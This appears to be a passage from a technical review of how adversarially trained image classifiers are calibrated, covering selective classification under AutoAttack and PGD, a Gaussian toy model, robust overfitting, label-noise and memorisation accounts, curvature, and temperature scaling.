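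| Method | Accuracy | AUGRC | Due to accuracy | Due to ranking | AUROC for errors | AUROC under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.6% | 12.3 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 0.975 | 0.777 |
| AT-AWP | 53.6% | 11.6 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 0.966 | 0.766 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.8 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 0.930 | 0.776 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 11.3 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 0.939 | 0.782 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 0.932 | 0.776 |
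| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 14.0 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 0.932 | 0.765 |

Accuracy accounts for most of every AUGRC value. Under AutoAttack, IKL-AT's confidence scores rank its answers less well than AT's do, but IKL-AT makes enough fewer mistakes that its AUGRC is lower. IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP are weak on AUROC, but they have the lowest AUGRC of the six existing methods, even though Sournac and colleagues describe them as "comparatively weak" on AUGRC.

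The smaller network better illustrates what Sournac and colleagues describe. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the augmentations, IKL-AT has higher accuracy than AT under AutoAttack (49.8% against 48.2%) but a worse AUGRC (15.4 against 14.3), because the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for its lower AUROC (0.89 against 0.96). On CIFAR-100, by contrast, IKL-AT with the larger network has a better combined AUGRC than AT under all four augmentations. Better robustness can therefore come with better ranking, but an engineer can't assume that it will.

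None of this measures calibration. AUGRC and AUROC depend only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would leave both unchanged. Sournac and colleagues report no calibration error in the paper or its supplement. They use "overconfident mistakes" to mean mistakes that a system would accept, and finding such mistakes does not show that mean confidence exceeds accuracy.

### The choice of attack changes the ranking

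The AUROC columns in the table differ greatly. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the AT model is more confident in the wrong one about 3% of the time under AutoAttack and about 22% of the time under PGD-20. The differences between methods also nearly disappear under PGD-20, where all six have an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.79.

A likely reason is how the two attacks handle images that the classifier still gets right. PGD alters every image, so the classifier usually loses confidence even in its right answers. AutoAttack's standard code starts with copies of the clean images and replaces a copy only when an attack succeeds. If Sournac and colleagues scored the images that this code returns, the right answers kept the confidence they had on clean images while the wrong answers came from altered ones, which makes the two groups much easier to separate.

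The same difference could help explain why Grabinski and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for robust models under PGD, far above those Sournac and colleagues obtained with PGD-20. Differences in how PGD is implemented may also contribute, since some versions stop once the label changes or return the clean image when the attack fails. The reason remains uncertain because the two studies also used different models and training.

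*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) points out that AutoAttack, which needs only one success per image, is too easy a test for a system that tries to detect attacks. Several attacks may succeed on the same image, and the detector has to catch all of them. Similarly, a confidence threshold may reject the error that AutoAttack found but accept a more confident error on the same image. An attacker who aims for high confidence could do even more damage.

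### What declining to answer would cost

Sournac and colleagues also measured how many attacked images a model could answer while keeping the error rate among its accepted answers at 5%. For CIFAR-10 models with the larger network and AugMix, coverage under AutoAttack was 0.26 for TRADES-AWP, 0.23 for IKL-AT and 0.18 for TRADES-EMFF. Combining these figures with each model's accuracy shows what would happen to 1,000 attacked images:

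| Method | Answers accepted | Accepted but wrong | Right but rejected | Accepted with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 260 | 13 | about 277 | about 551 |
| IKL-AT | 230 | about 12 | about 335 | about 583 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 180 | 9 | about 328 | about 525 |

With TRADES-AWP, the system would pass 740 of the 1,000 images to a person or another fallback, although the model classified about 277 of those correctly. With a perfect ranking, the system could answer more than twice as many images at the same error rate.

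Coverage can be this low even though AUROC is above 0.9. TRADES-AWP gets about 476 of the 1,000 images wrong, and the 5% limit allows only 13 of those errors among 260 accepted answers. The threshold therefore has to exclude about 97% of the errors, and at that level it also excludes more than half of the right answers.

If the system lowers the threshold to answer more often, mistakes accumulate quickly. Sournac and colleagues found that most of the failures occur at moderate to high coverage, and they conclude that uncertainty "no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions". That conclusion is too strong, given the AUROC values in their supplement. Low accuracy alone makes many of these failures unavoidable. A model that gets 524 of 1,000 images right will make at least 276 mistakes if it answers 800 of them, however well it ranks its answers by confidence.

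Adversarial training is still a large improvement over standard training. The standard CIFAR-10 models that Grabinski and colleagues trained have zero accuracy under AutoAttack, so no threshold could give them a 5% error rate on attacked images. But the robust models' coverage depends on a threshold that fits the attacked images. If an engineer sets the threshold on clean images, where fewer answers are wrong, far more than 5% of the accepted answers could be wrong during an attack.

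## Why does training on attacked inputs lower confidence on ordinary ones?

Adversarial training fits a classifier's confidence to attacked inputs, which it often misclassifies. Clean inputs are easier to classify, so the same confidence is too low for them. A model with a single input illustrates this, because its best classifier has an exact formula. The same mechanism probably explains much of the underconfidence in real networks, but some measurements don't fit it.

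### A classifier with one input

The following example is an illustration and does not come from a paper. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one number x, which has a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ². The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. Comparing the two normal densities gives their correct value:

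log-odds(x) = [(x + μ)² − (x − μ)²] / 2σ² = 2μx / σ²

Log-odds of v correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ) for the label +1.

We now train a logistic model, whose log-odds are a constant times x, against an attacker with a budget ε smaller than μ. The loss on a positive case rises as x falls, so the attacker subtracts ε. The attacker adds ε for a negative case. Every training input becomes x − yε, and the attacked data again form two normal distributions, with means μ − ε and −(μ − ε). The best model for them has log-odds of 2(μ − ε)x / σ².

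With μ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the correct log-odds for clean data are 2x, but the trained model's are only x. The table shows this model's results under no attack, the attack it was trained on, and a stronger one. In the two columns for x = 1, x is the input the model receives, after any attack.

| Attack at test time | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Model's confidence at x = 1 | Correct confidence at x = 1 | Repairing temperature |
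|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.599 | 0.679 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 2 |

The model applies the same rule in every row, but whether it is underconfident, calibrated or overconfident depends on the attack. Between the first row and the last, its mean confidence drops by only 0.06, while its accuracy drops by 0.24.

If the attacker shifts inputs by δ at test time, the correct log-odds are 2(μ − δ)x / σ², and the repairing temperature is

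T = (μ − ε) / (μ − δ)

Ordinary training (ε = 0) gives a model that is calibrated on clean data but overconfident under every attack weaker than μ. Once the attack strength δ exceeds μ, the model's most confident answers are the most likely to be wrong, and temperature scaling with a positive temperature can't help. Standard image classifiers behave similarly under PGD attacks.

Adversarial training does not make the classifier in this example more robust. The ordinary model and the adversarially trained one both switch labels at x = 0, so they make the same mistakes at every attack strength. Adversarial training can reduce mistakes only if the classifier has several features it can use.

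### Several features

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, solved the version with any number of features. The two classes have means μ and −μ, which are now lists of numbers, and share a covariance matrix Σ. The attacker's best strategy is to shift every input by the same amount z* towards the other class, choosing the permitted shift that brings the two means closest together on a scale set by Σ. When the classes are equally common, the best classifier of any kind, linear or not, has log-odds of

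2(μ − z*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

These are the correct log-odds for the attacked data. The proof gives a lower and an upper bound on the minimum achievable loss. If the attacker always shifts by z*, every classifier has at least a certain loss. The linear classifier above never exceeds that loss under any attack, so neither side can do better.

Suppose the features are independent, each has variance 1, and the attacker may change each one by up to ε. Adversarial training then gives a feature with mean μᵢ the weight 2(μᵢ − ε) if μᵢ is larger than ε, and 0 otherwise. With feature means of 1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.5, ordinary training gives weights of 2 and 1, while adversarial training gives 1 and 0. Dropping the weaker feature lowers clean accuracy from 0.868 to 0.841 and raises accuracy under attack from 0.673 to 0.691.

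The underconfidence comes from halving the weight on the remaining feature, and a temperature of 0.5 still corrects it. Dropping the other feature lowers accuracy but doesn't cause underconfidence, because a classifier can be calibrated while ignoring useful information.

Bhagoji and colleagues do not discuss calibration, but their formula implies a repairing temperature for clean data with equally common classes:

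T = 1 − (largest drop in log-odds that the attack can cause) / (mean log-odds in favour of the correct class)

Both quantities refer to the trained model's own log-odds. T is below 1 unless the attacker can make the two classes identical, in which case the model learns nothing. So for normal data of this kind, the ideal adversarially trained model is always underconfident on clean inputs.

### What holds for other distributions

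Part of this result extends well beyond normal distributions. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, treat adversarial training with two classes as a game between a learner, who picks a function, and an adversary, who moves the inputs. They prove that the order in which the two choose makes no difference. They also prove that a function and an attack are both optimal exactly when two conditions hold:

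- The attack does as much damage to that function as any permitted attack could.
- At almost every attacked input, the function minimises the ordinary expected loss.

With cross-entropy, the second condition amounts to calibration. If the label +1 has probability η at some attacked input, the expected loss of reporting probability p for that label is −η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = η. An optimal classifier therefore reports the correct probabilities on optimally attacked inputs. Frank and Niles-Weed do not draw this conclusion. In their field, "calibration" usually refers to whether minimising a convenient loss also minimises the number of errors.

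Their theory also suggests that changing the loss would not remove the effect. They construct a single function that gives the probability of +1 at each point, and show that it yields an optimal classifier for every loss they consider. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) adds that attacks optimal for such a loss are also optimal for causing errors.

The calibration guarantee assumes that the data distribution is known and that the classifier can be any function. It applies only to the adversary's optimal strategy in the game, and the classifier may be miscalibrated under another attack that does equal damage. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether the classifier is calibrated on clean inputs. If the classes are so far apart that no permitted attack can confuse them, the ideal classifier is fully confident and always right, with or without an attack.

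Photographs may be closer to that case than to the overlapping normal distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues looked for pairs of training images from two CIFAR-10 classes that an attacker could turn into the same image. Any classifier must give such an image low confidence. With 5,000 images per class, some classifier could have zero loss on every attacked training image until the ℓ2 budget reached about 4, eight times the leaderboard's. Such pairs may be more common in the full population, since they also found with simulated data that samples understate the overlap, especially when the inputs have many dimensions.

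### Why a real network would still lose confidence

Real networks make mistakes on attacked images even where an ideal classifier would not, and these mistakes can lower their confidence on clean images too. If plain adversarial training has reached a minimum, and the attack always finds the worst alteration, then multiplying all the logits by a number slightly above or below 1 cannot reduce the training loss. Fitting a temperature to the attacked training images would therefore give T = 1, which means the scale of the logits suits the network's error rate on attacked images. The network makes fewer errors on clean images, which would normally call for larger logits.

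TRADES lowers confidence differently. It adds a penalty for differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images, and shrinking all the logits usually reduces that penalty. Minimizing the combined loss therefore tends to produce smaller logits, and so lower confidence, than training on clean images alone.

This argument concerns training images, which a network can memorise. When Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 1, the loss fell to zero on attacked training images but was about 1 on attacked test images. At zero training loss, training no longer pushes the network to lower its confidence, so overfitting works against the underconfidence.

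Limited data can raise confidence even in very simple models. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and the examples far outnumber the parameters. In the one-input example, adversarial training is logistic regression on shifted data, so a model fitted to a finite sample would probably be somewhat more confident than the formula predicts.

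### A parallel case with unfamiliar images

Other methods besides attacks can also make training inputs harder than test inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained networks on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, with attacks on both. Their method, RATIO, trains the networks to predict the correct label on familiar images and to give all classes equal probability on unfamiliar ones.

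If an image is equally likely to be a familiar cat or something unfamiliar, the best confidence for "cat" under this training is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. That is too low on a test set without unfamiliar images. One RATIO network had an ECE of 0.200 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.066 on a half-and-half mix of ordinary images and unfamiliar ones with random labels. A network adversarially trained only on familiar images had an ECE of 0.011 on the ordinary images and 0.242 on the mix.

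Augustin and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to this mismatch between training and test data. Their results on house numbers support this explanation. Unfamiliar images are easy to tell from photographs of house numbers, so there is little need for the network to lower its confidence. On the house-number data, the same kind of RATIO network had an ECE of only 0.012 before rescaling.

### Does a larger budget lower confidence more?

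The one-input formula predicts that the best temperature falls as the training budget grows. Augustin and colleagues trained networks with no attack and with two ℓ2 budgets, keeping the architecture and most other settings the same on each dataset, which allows a cleaner test than comparing models from different research groups. They report these best temperatures on validation images:

| Validation images | Ordinary training | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
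|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.43 | about 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.17 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The budgets are 0.25 and 0.5 for the small images and 1.75 and 3.5 for restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine larger ones. Adversarial training lowers the best temperature on all four datasets. The larger budget lowers it further on the two CIFAR datasets, as the formula predicts. It doesn't on the other two, but their networks were already so well calibrated that the exact temperature matters little.

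The CIFAR-10.1 row also shows that lower confidence need not mean underconfidence. Ordinary training gives overconfident predictions there, and adversarial training with these budgets removes only part of the excess. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a much stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 keeps 70% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of that size but only 31% under the ℓ∞ attack. The greater strength of the ℓ∞ attack may be why underconfidence is so common among the ℓ∞ models on the leaderboard.

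As in the one-input example, the same network can be underconfident or overconfident depending on how hard the test inputs are. Croce and colleagues found that the ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues is slightly underconfident on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Augustin and colleagues tested the same network on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes, on which classifiers are usually less accurate. They found a best temperature of 1.20, which indicates overconfidence.

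Grabinski and colleagues found that robust CIFAR-10 models were worse calibrated under PGD than on clean images. This counts against the example, which implies that calibration should improve when the test attack matches the training attack. Overfitting could explain the result, since confidence that suits attacked training images would be too high for attacked test images. The models also came from many training recipes, so the test attack did not exactly match every model's training attack.

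### Smoothness and the scale of the logits

In the one-input example, adversarial training halves the slope of the log-odds, from 2 to 1. Log-odds equal the slope times the distance from the decision boundary, so halving the slope also halves the log-odds at every input. Real networks have no single slope, but Croce and colleagues measured something similar, the local Lipschitz constant:

L = average over images of max ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₁ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞

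Here x₁ and x₂ are any two alterations of the same image within 8/255, and f(x) is the output of the network or of one of its layers. A small constant means the output changes slowly as the image changes. Croce and colleagues approximated the maximum with 50 steps of PGD and averaged over 256 images. Among networks with the same architecture, the standard one had the largest constant at every layer. Across architectures, higher robust accuracy was associated with a smaller constant at the output.

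A small Lipschitz constant at the output is closely tied to small logits, so it is not an independent explanation for low confidence. For example, dividing a robust network's logits by a temperature of 0.7 would raise the constant by about 43% without changing robust accuracy. Robustness depends on the gap between the leading logits relative to how fast that gap can change, and rescaling affects both equally. A robust network therefore doesn't have to be underconfident.

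Croce and colleagues also measured smoothness after scaling each output to length 1, which removes the effect of logit size. With this scaling, the robust networks' smoothness was within the same order of magnitude at every layer. Without it, two of the most robust networks looked unusually rough in their middle layers, perhaps because they use a different activation function.

The scale of the logits may also explain why models that maximise the margin are overconfident. Scaling up all the logits together does not change the distance from an image to the decision boundary, so maximising that distance does not by itself limit confidence. Adapting the perturbation to each image may also contribute, because it can perturb difficult images less than a fixed budget would. The network then trains on fewer images it cannot classify, so training lowers its confidence less. Croce and colleagues offer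 no mechanism, but their leaderboard fits this second explanation. Among the downloadable robust CIFAR-10 models, the margin-maximising ones have the lowest robust accuracy in both norms, at 41% for ℓ∞ and 66% for each of the two ℓ2 models. In the one-input example, however, weaker training attacks would only reduce underconfidence, so overconfidence on clean images needs another cause, such as limited data.

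The model by Pang and colleagues, with its ECE of 0.70, is an extreme case of small logits. A network can normally raise its confidence by lengthening its feature vectors or the weight vectors of its last layer, but this model normalises both, so its logits depend only on the angles between them and a multiplier the designer chose. If the other nine logits are equal, its mean confidence of about 0.15 means the leading logit is ahead by only 0.46. For its confidence to match its 85% accuracy, the lead would have to be 3.9, which would require dividing the logits by a temperature of about 0.12. The one-input formula would give a temperature that low only if the training budget removed 88% of the distance between the class means, so most of this model's underconfidence probably comes from the design of its output layer.

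## Why do wrong answers under attack grow more confident as training goes on?

Late in adversarial training, a network begins to memorise its attacked training images, and its confidence rises with its accuracy on them. The higher confidence carries over to attacked test images, where its accuracy is falling. Stopping training early avoids much of the resulting calibration error, but not all of it.

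### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this loss of accuracy robust overfitting. It typically goes as follows:

1. Training starts with a high learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Robust accuracy rises at a similar pace on training and test images.
2. The learning rate drops, usually to a tenth of its value. Robust accuracy on test images jumps and soon reaches its peak.
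3. Training continues. Robust accuracy climbs towards 100% on the training images and falls on the test images.

In ordinary training, by contrast, test performance usually keeps improving until the end. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on four datasets. It was worst on ImageNet, where the error under an ℓ∞ attack rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5% by the end of training. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the overfitting.

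Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) report typical figures for a ResNet-18 in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. The table compares the most robust checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) with the network at the end of training. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

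| Dataset | Training | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 48.81% | 43.19% | 82.52% | 83.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10% | 48.17% | 82.95% | 82.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 24.95% | 19.66% | 55.81% | 56.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71% | 23.78% | 56.37% | 56.01% |

With plain adversarial training, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls by more than five percentage points, so an engineer who tracked only clean accuracy would miss the decline.

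### Confidence during training

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, followed confidence through a training run of this kind on CIFAR-10. As training went on, the network became more confident in its right answers and also in its wrong ones. Its ECE under attack rose steeply:

| Attack | ECE at the most robust checkpoint | ECE at the end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.18 | 0.43 |
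| Square Attack | 0.07 | 0.39 |

The rise under Square Attack shows that the problem is not peculiar to gradient-based attacks.

At the end of training, the network gets only 41.4% of images right under a 20-step PGD attack, and its ECE is 0.43. Underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE that large, because mean confidence would have to be below zero. If the network is instead overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is about 0.84. Its wrong answers must then average at least about 0.73, because its right answers can't have a confidence above 1.

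If the network is already overconfident at the most robust checkpoint, where accuracy is 50.7%, the same calculation gives a mean confidence of about 0.69 there. In that case, falling accuracy accounts for about 0.09 of the increase in ECE under PGD, and rising confidence for the other 0.16. These estimates are rough because the accuracies come from a slightly longer attack. The calculation also assumes the usual value of 1 for an exponent that Yu and colleagues leave unspecified in their ECE formula.

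One study found that plain adversarial training gives better calibration on clean images than standard training, but Croce and colleagues found the opposite for models on the leaderboard. Overfitting may explain part of the difference. If a network is underconfident on clean images, a late rise in confidence happens to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. A model saved at an early checkpoint would miss this correction.

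### What early stopping changes

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. With it, Rice and colleagues reduced the error of plain adversarial training under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 51.4% to 43.2%, matching the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which many researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. Used alone, penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping.

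In the measurements by Yu and colleagues, early stopping would also remove more than half of the final ECE under PGD and about four fifths of it under Square Attack. But the remaining ECE of 0.18 under PGD is still large, and it could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence. Early stopping selects the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, which may not be the best calibrated one.

### The noisy-label argument

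One explanation for robust overfitting is noise in the training labels. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, note that an attacked image keeps the label of its clean original. This label is one-hot, meaning it gives one class a probability of 1 and all the others 0. But the attack has made the image look less like that class, so its true class probabilities may have shifted.

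Suppose 100 nearly identical training images all clearly show cats. After an attack, each has a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being something else. If the labels were redrawn from these probabilities, about 90 images would be labeled "cat", but all 100 keep that label in the training set. About 10% of the labels are therefore wrong. The correct confidence in "cat" is 0.9, but the loss on the original labels is lowest at a confidence of 1.

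Dong, Liu and Shang tested this idea in several ways. They gave a network ordinary training on a fixed set of attacked images, and it clearly overfitted when the attack budget was large, for example 16/255. It did not overfit on clean images or on images with random Gaussian noise, even when the noise was strong enough to make the test error comparable. Difficult images alone are therefore not enough to cause overfitting.

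They also trained a wide network for much longer than usual. Its robust test error rose, then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Researchers had seen this pattern, called double descent, in ordinary training, where it often requires many wrong labels. Finally, they replaced the one-hot labels with adjusted probabilities from an adversarially trained network. The drop in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints shrank from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25.

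Yu and colleagues add evidence from the gradient norm, the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. In ordinary training, the norm can shrink to zero when the labels are correct, but it can grow when many labels are wrong and the network begins to fit them. In adversarial training, the norm stayed almost constant until the learning rate dropped, then grew unevenly until training ended.

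The smaller losses under TRADES in the table from Wu and colleagues seem to fit the argument too, because TRADES never applies a one-hot label directly to an attacked image. But this protection is not reliable. When Rice and colleagues trained a wide network with TRADES, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. TRADES still uses one-hot labels for clean images, and once the network is certain about those images, the penalty on differing predictions pushes the network toward near-certainty on the attacked versions as well.

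### Are the labels really wrong?

The usual budgets are small enough that a person would still give an attacked image its original label. The classes also seem to stay distinct. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. Bhagoji and colleagues found that training images from two classes could become identical at an ℓ2 budget of about 4, which is well above that.

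The theorem of Dong, Liu and Shang doesn't settle the question. It gives a minimum amount of label noise that grows with the ambiguity of the clean images and, as long as the budget is not too large, with the budget. If every clean image has one certain label, that minimum is zero.

One-hot labels might still do harm even when they are correct. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that some images lie close to a decision boundary, so a network should have low confidence in their attacked versions. When they trained two networks from different random starts, largely the same training images were hard for both under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come from the images more than from any one network.

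Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose a more specific mechanism. Some features are shared by several classes. Cars and trucks, for example, both have wheels. Wheels help a network tell a car from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck", which a one-hot label penalises. Wei and colleagues found that their network relied increasingly on shared features until its most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and then relied on them less, losing evidence that would have helped it classify attacked test images. Relying less on shared features would also lower the scores of rival classes and so raise confidence, although Wei and colleagues did not measure calibration.

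### Noise or memorisation?

Noisy labels alone cannot explain the overconfidence. Researchers use the original labels for attacked images in both training and testing. A network that learned only patterns shared by the training and test images would therefore be calibrated under that attack, because its confidence would match how often the original label applies to images like the one it sees. It can become overconfident only if it fits details of individual training images that do not carry over to new ones.

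Networks have enough capacity to memorize attacked training images. Dong, Xu and colleagues gave every training image a random label, and a network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked versions of those images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on random labels, which they attribute to unstable gradients.

A similar rise in confidence occurs in ordinary training. Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, counted training images with a loss below 0.2, or a probability above 0.82 on the labelled class. The share of such images suddenly rose by 20% soon after the learning rate dropped, just as a gap opened between training and test accuracy. Removing the newly confident images from training narrowed the gap a little, from 4.84 to 4.42 percentage points, while removing the images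 that had been confident all along widened it to 5.57.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar surge at the start of robust overfitting, both on the attacked training images and on their clean originals, which the network had never trained on. Memorising an attacked image therefore tends to raise the network's confidence on the clean version too.

Memorisation is thus enough to explain why confidence rises. The label arguments are more useful for explaining why adversarial training also loses test accuracy, which ordinary training usually does not. Current experiments can't cleanly separate the two causes. Dong, Xu and colleagues found no robust overfitting at small budgets, but small budgets should both reduce label noise and make the task easier to learn. Softer labels reduce overfitting, but they also stop complete certainty from lowering the training loss, so they would help even if every original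 label were correct.

### Does curvature offer a better explanation?

Another possible cause is the shape of the loss around the network's weights. At a sharp (highly curved) solution, small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked sharpness and ECE throughout training on CIFAR-10. On training images, the two rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92 for five training algorithms. On test images, the correlation was at least 0.96 for three algorithms, but 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon.

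These experiments trained a small network on clean images only, so they do not test the explanation for adversarially trained classifiers. Morosini and colleagues later added a TRADES-style penalty in an experiment with a larger network. The penalty alone lowered ECE with three of four algorithms, for example from 0.081 to 0.062 with stochastic gradient descent. But the researchers report ECE only on clean images, where robust overfitting does the least harm.

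Their theory also makes curvature look more like a companion of miscalibration than its cause. It relates both to the margin m, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. With K classes,

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · average of exp(−m)

and a similar limit applies to sharpness if the logits do not respond too strongly to changes in the weights. As a network fits its training images, their margins grow and both limits shrink. A wrong answer on a test image has a negative margin, however, and greater confidence in that answer makes the margin more negative. ECE on test images can therefore rise while the training images look ever better calibrated. An algorithm designed to find flat solutions did keep sharpness low, but ECE on the training images followed much the same path as in ordinary training.

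Studies of adversarial training connect flatness with robustness. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared four measures of a network's complexity and found that flatness of the loss with respect to the weights most reliably predicted the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Wu and colleagues found a flatter loss after training with softened labels. Neither result shows that flatness improves calibration under attack.

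Curvature, however, weakens the evidence for noisy labels from the growing gradient norm that Yu and colleagues observed. The norm began to grow exactly when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpest curvature is too large for the learning rate, so this cut lets training settle in regions about ten times as sharp. Gradients can be larger there even if every label is correct.

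## What can rescaling the outputs after training repair, and what can it hide?

Temperature scaling can correct a robust classifier's confidence on one kind of input without changing its answers. But if the classifier is overconfident on clean inputs and underconfident on attacked ones, or the reverse, a single temperature can't correct both. Temperature scaling also hardly affects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Extremely large or small logits can make common attacks fail, so the model looks more robust than it is.

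### A free repair, but only of confidence

Rescaling leaves both clean accuracy and robustness unchanged. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, put this in a formula for networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the logits can change as the image changes. If the correct logit leads the next one by a margin m, no alteration with an ℓ2 size below

R = m / (√2 · L)

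can change the answer. Temperature scaling divides both m and L by T, so R stays the same.

Unlike rescaling after training, changing the scale during training affects what the network learns. Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks under fixed limits on L. With a limit of 1, the network was 63% accurate on clean images and underconfident by 23 percentage points. A temperature of about 0.54 minimised its ECE, but no temperature could make it more accurate. With a limit of 32, the network was 87% accurate on clean images and had an ECE of 0.016 without rescaling, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 42%, compared with 47% for the network with a limit of 1.

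A robust model may need a temperature T above or below 1. Most of the ℓ∞ models on the RobustBench leaderboard need a T below 1, and rescaling brings their calibration much closer to that of a standard model. But a ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained on PGD attacks was overconfident on clean images by 7.6 percentage points, which calls for a T above 1. Overfitting late in training is one possible cause of this overconfidence.

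### One temperature for different inputs

In the one-input example, repairing the calibration took a temperature of 0.5 on clean data and 2 under an attack stronger than the one used in training, so no single temperature can repair both.

Studies of natural changes to images show that a temperature fitted on clean images can fail to improve calibration on changed ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images. For one of them, a temperature fitted on clear images raised the ECE on cloudy ones from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe changes, corrections of this kind can make calibration worse.

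However, the temperatures that Kireev and colleagues fitted on clean images also improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This can happen when a network is overconfident on both kinds of image, because a temperature above 1 lowers its confidence on both.

*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes the failures of temperatures fitted on clean images to a difference in image difficulty. The best correction depends on how hard the calibration images are, and shifted test images are usually harder.

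### Rescaling barely changes the ranking

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. With three or more it can, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) illustrates with this example:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two moderately strong rivals to the leading class, and the second has one very close rival and one distant one. Raising T gives the moderate rivals more weight, which reverses the order of the two inputs when they are ranked by confidence. According to the same work, very few inputs are expected to change places this way.

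*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling improved ECE on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cars, but did not bring selective classification closer to a perfect ranking. Deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, improved both.

Rescaling can therefore do little to reduce the share of images that a robust model must leave unclassified to keep its error rate low. The best model that Sournac and colleagues tested with AugMix could classify only 26% of attacked images at a 5% error rate. A new temperature would change the confidence threshold needed to reach that error rate, but it would hardly change the 26%.

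### Which images should set the temperature?

Fitting the temperature on clean validation images suits a system that rarely faces attacks, while fitting it on attacked images suits one that faces the same attack at the same strength. Fitting it on a mixture can hide errors on both kinds of image. Suppose a classifier is underconfident by 0.15 on clean images and overconfident by 0.10 under attack. On an equal mixture, it is underconfident by only 0.025, so the best single temperature could be close to 1, which would leave both errors in place.

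Another option is to keep several temperatures. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) makes increasingly corrupted copies of the calibration images and uses the model's confidence to judge which copy best resembles the test images. An engineer could build similar sets from images attacked at different budgets. But confidence is a poor guide to an attack's strength, because an attack can raise confidence as well as lower it.

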